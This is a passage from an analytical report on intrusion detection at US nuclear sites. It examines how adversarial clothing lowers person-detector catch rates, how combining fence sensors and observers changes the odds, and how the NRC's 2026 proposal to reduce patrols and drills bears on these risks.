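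Y-12 also makes an a of 0.95 look optimistic. If alarm checkers judged only half of the alarms correctly, the site in the example would catch an intruder in ordinary clothes 63% of the time and one in the loud garment 64% of the time. The pattern would not help its wearer, because staff would have dismissed many of the alarms it prevents. If the same complacency also halved h, the figures would be 55% and 37%, and the pattern would help its wearer again.

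### Sensors that ignore appearance

The most direct defence is to add a sensor that doesn't respond to how people look, such as one that detects movement of a fence or an interrupted beam. A second camera may not be enough, because researchers have made clothes that fool detectors that combine visible and thermal images.

How the site combines its sensors matters a great deal. Suppose it adds a fence sensor that detects 90% of intrusions regardless of clothing, and whose misses are independent of the person detector's. The other values are the same as in the first table.

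| Arrangement | Ordinary clothes | Loud garment | Quieter garment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person detector alone | 93% | 68% | 57% |
| Either device can raise the alarm | 96% | 95% | 93% |
| Both devices must agree | 87% | 67% | 54% |

The pattern loses nearly all its value if either the fence sensor or the person detector can raise the alarm alone. If both must agree, the fence sensor gives no protection against the clothing, because a person detector fooled by the pattern can cancel the sensor's alarms.

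Sites have reason to make the devices agree, because animals and wind set off outdoor sensors and frequent false alarms wear operators down, as may have happened at Y-12. Software that checks the picture for a person can remove many of those alarms, but it will also remove a real one whenever it misses the intruder.

A safer arrangement would use the software to sort the alarms, so that operators look first at those where it detects a person but still look at the rest. This fits the eCFR requirement that operators assess all alarms. It doesn't save as much labour, and a site with too many false alarms would still have to fix or replace the sensors that cause them.

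### Watching that doesn't wait for the detector

Independent observation is more valuable when the detector is under attack. Suppose a site cuts patrols and live viewing, and observers catch only a third as many intruders as before. In the worked example, h falls from 0.3 to 0.1 for ordinary clothes and from 0.6 to 0.2 for the loud garment. The site still catches 91% of intruders in ordinary clothes, down from 93%, but only 35% of those in the loud garment, down from 68%.

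A manager who tested the new arrangement only with people in ordinary clothes would see almost no loss, so the cut would seem like a sensible saving until someone arrived whom the software couldn't detect.

In June 2026, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian nuclear plants in the US, proposed replacing many detailed security requirements with general performance standards (NRC, 2026). The proposal keeps the two staffed alarm stations. It drops the specific requirements for isolation zones, continuous surveillance and random patrols, and instead requires surveillance "as needed" to meet the standards. It also replaces the photo badge rule with a requirement for some kind of personnel identification system.

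The NRC argues that modern technology can match or exceed what the old lighting and surveillance requirements achieved, and that it has better range and accuracy than a person watching in dim light. That may well be true for ordinary intruders, but adversarial clothing is an exception because it attacks the technology. A plant could keep its patrols under the proposal, and plants that comply with the present rule wouldn't have to change anything.

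Critics have concentrated on other parts of the proposal. In *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists objects mainly to letting plants rely on local police for armed response and to accepting larger radiation releases. He also says the aim is to save owners money on security staff and programmes. If plants save money by reducing patrols, h will fall.

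The current rule still applies. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), last updated in September, gives 12 January 2027 as the expected date for the final version.

### Dress rules

A dress rule makes it easier for observers to decide whether someone belongs. Without one, a guard who stopped everyone in unusual clothes would mostly stop colleagues, and would soon give up. If everyone in an area has to wear the same outer clothing, a guard has reason to question anyone wearing a different garment, whether its pattern is garish or tasteful.

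Outer clothing supplied by the site also covers whatever the wearer has on underneath, so a printed shirt has no effect on the cameras. This helps only with people who come in through the proper entrance, and visitors and managers have to wear the clothing too.

Clothing can't prove who someone is, so a dress rule has to supplement badges and identity checks. The rule also depends on an up-to-date work schedule. At Y-12, better information about who was supposed to be working might have cast doubt on the maintenance explanation sooner than any uniform would have.

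### Drills that include such clothing

Sites already test their equipment, but the tests have to cover the function that matters. At Y-12, officials checked that a device was sending a signal but not that all its features worked. The DOE Office of Inspector General concluded that one of the features, if it had been working, would probably have revealed the trespassers as soon as they entered the security zone. Similarly, a person detector can pass a test with a volunteer in plain clothes and still fail to detect someone wearing a printed pattern.

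The largest security drills at US power plants are force-on-force exercises, in which a mock attacking team tests the guards. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that by 2028 the plants will take over running the regulator's inspection drills, while the regulator observes. The June proposal would also cut smaller tactical drills from four a year to two and require each guard to join a full exercise every three years instead of every year.

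These changes leave fewer occasions to try out unusual clothing, but a clothing test doesn't need a full mock attack. Volunteers can walk through a monitored area under close supervision, some in the site's normal work clothes, some in an adversarial garment and some in an equally loud but harmless print.

If the true rates were 93% for ordinary clothes and 68% for the loud garment, a site would need about 40 walks in each outfit to have a four in five chance of finding a statistically significant difference. A smaller difference would take many more walks to detect.

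The site should record three separate results for each walk: whether the detector raised an alarm, whether the person checking the alarm judged it correctly, and whether anyone reported the walker without an alarm. A single pass or fail can hide a serious weakness. In the worked example, the site catches 93% of people in ordinary clothes even though its independent observers miss 70% of them. The site should protect these results as carefully as its security plans, because they would show outsiders where it is weak.
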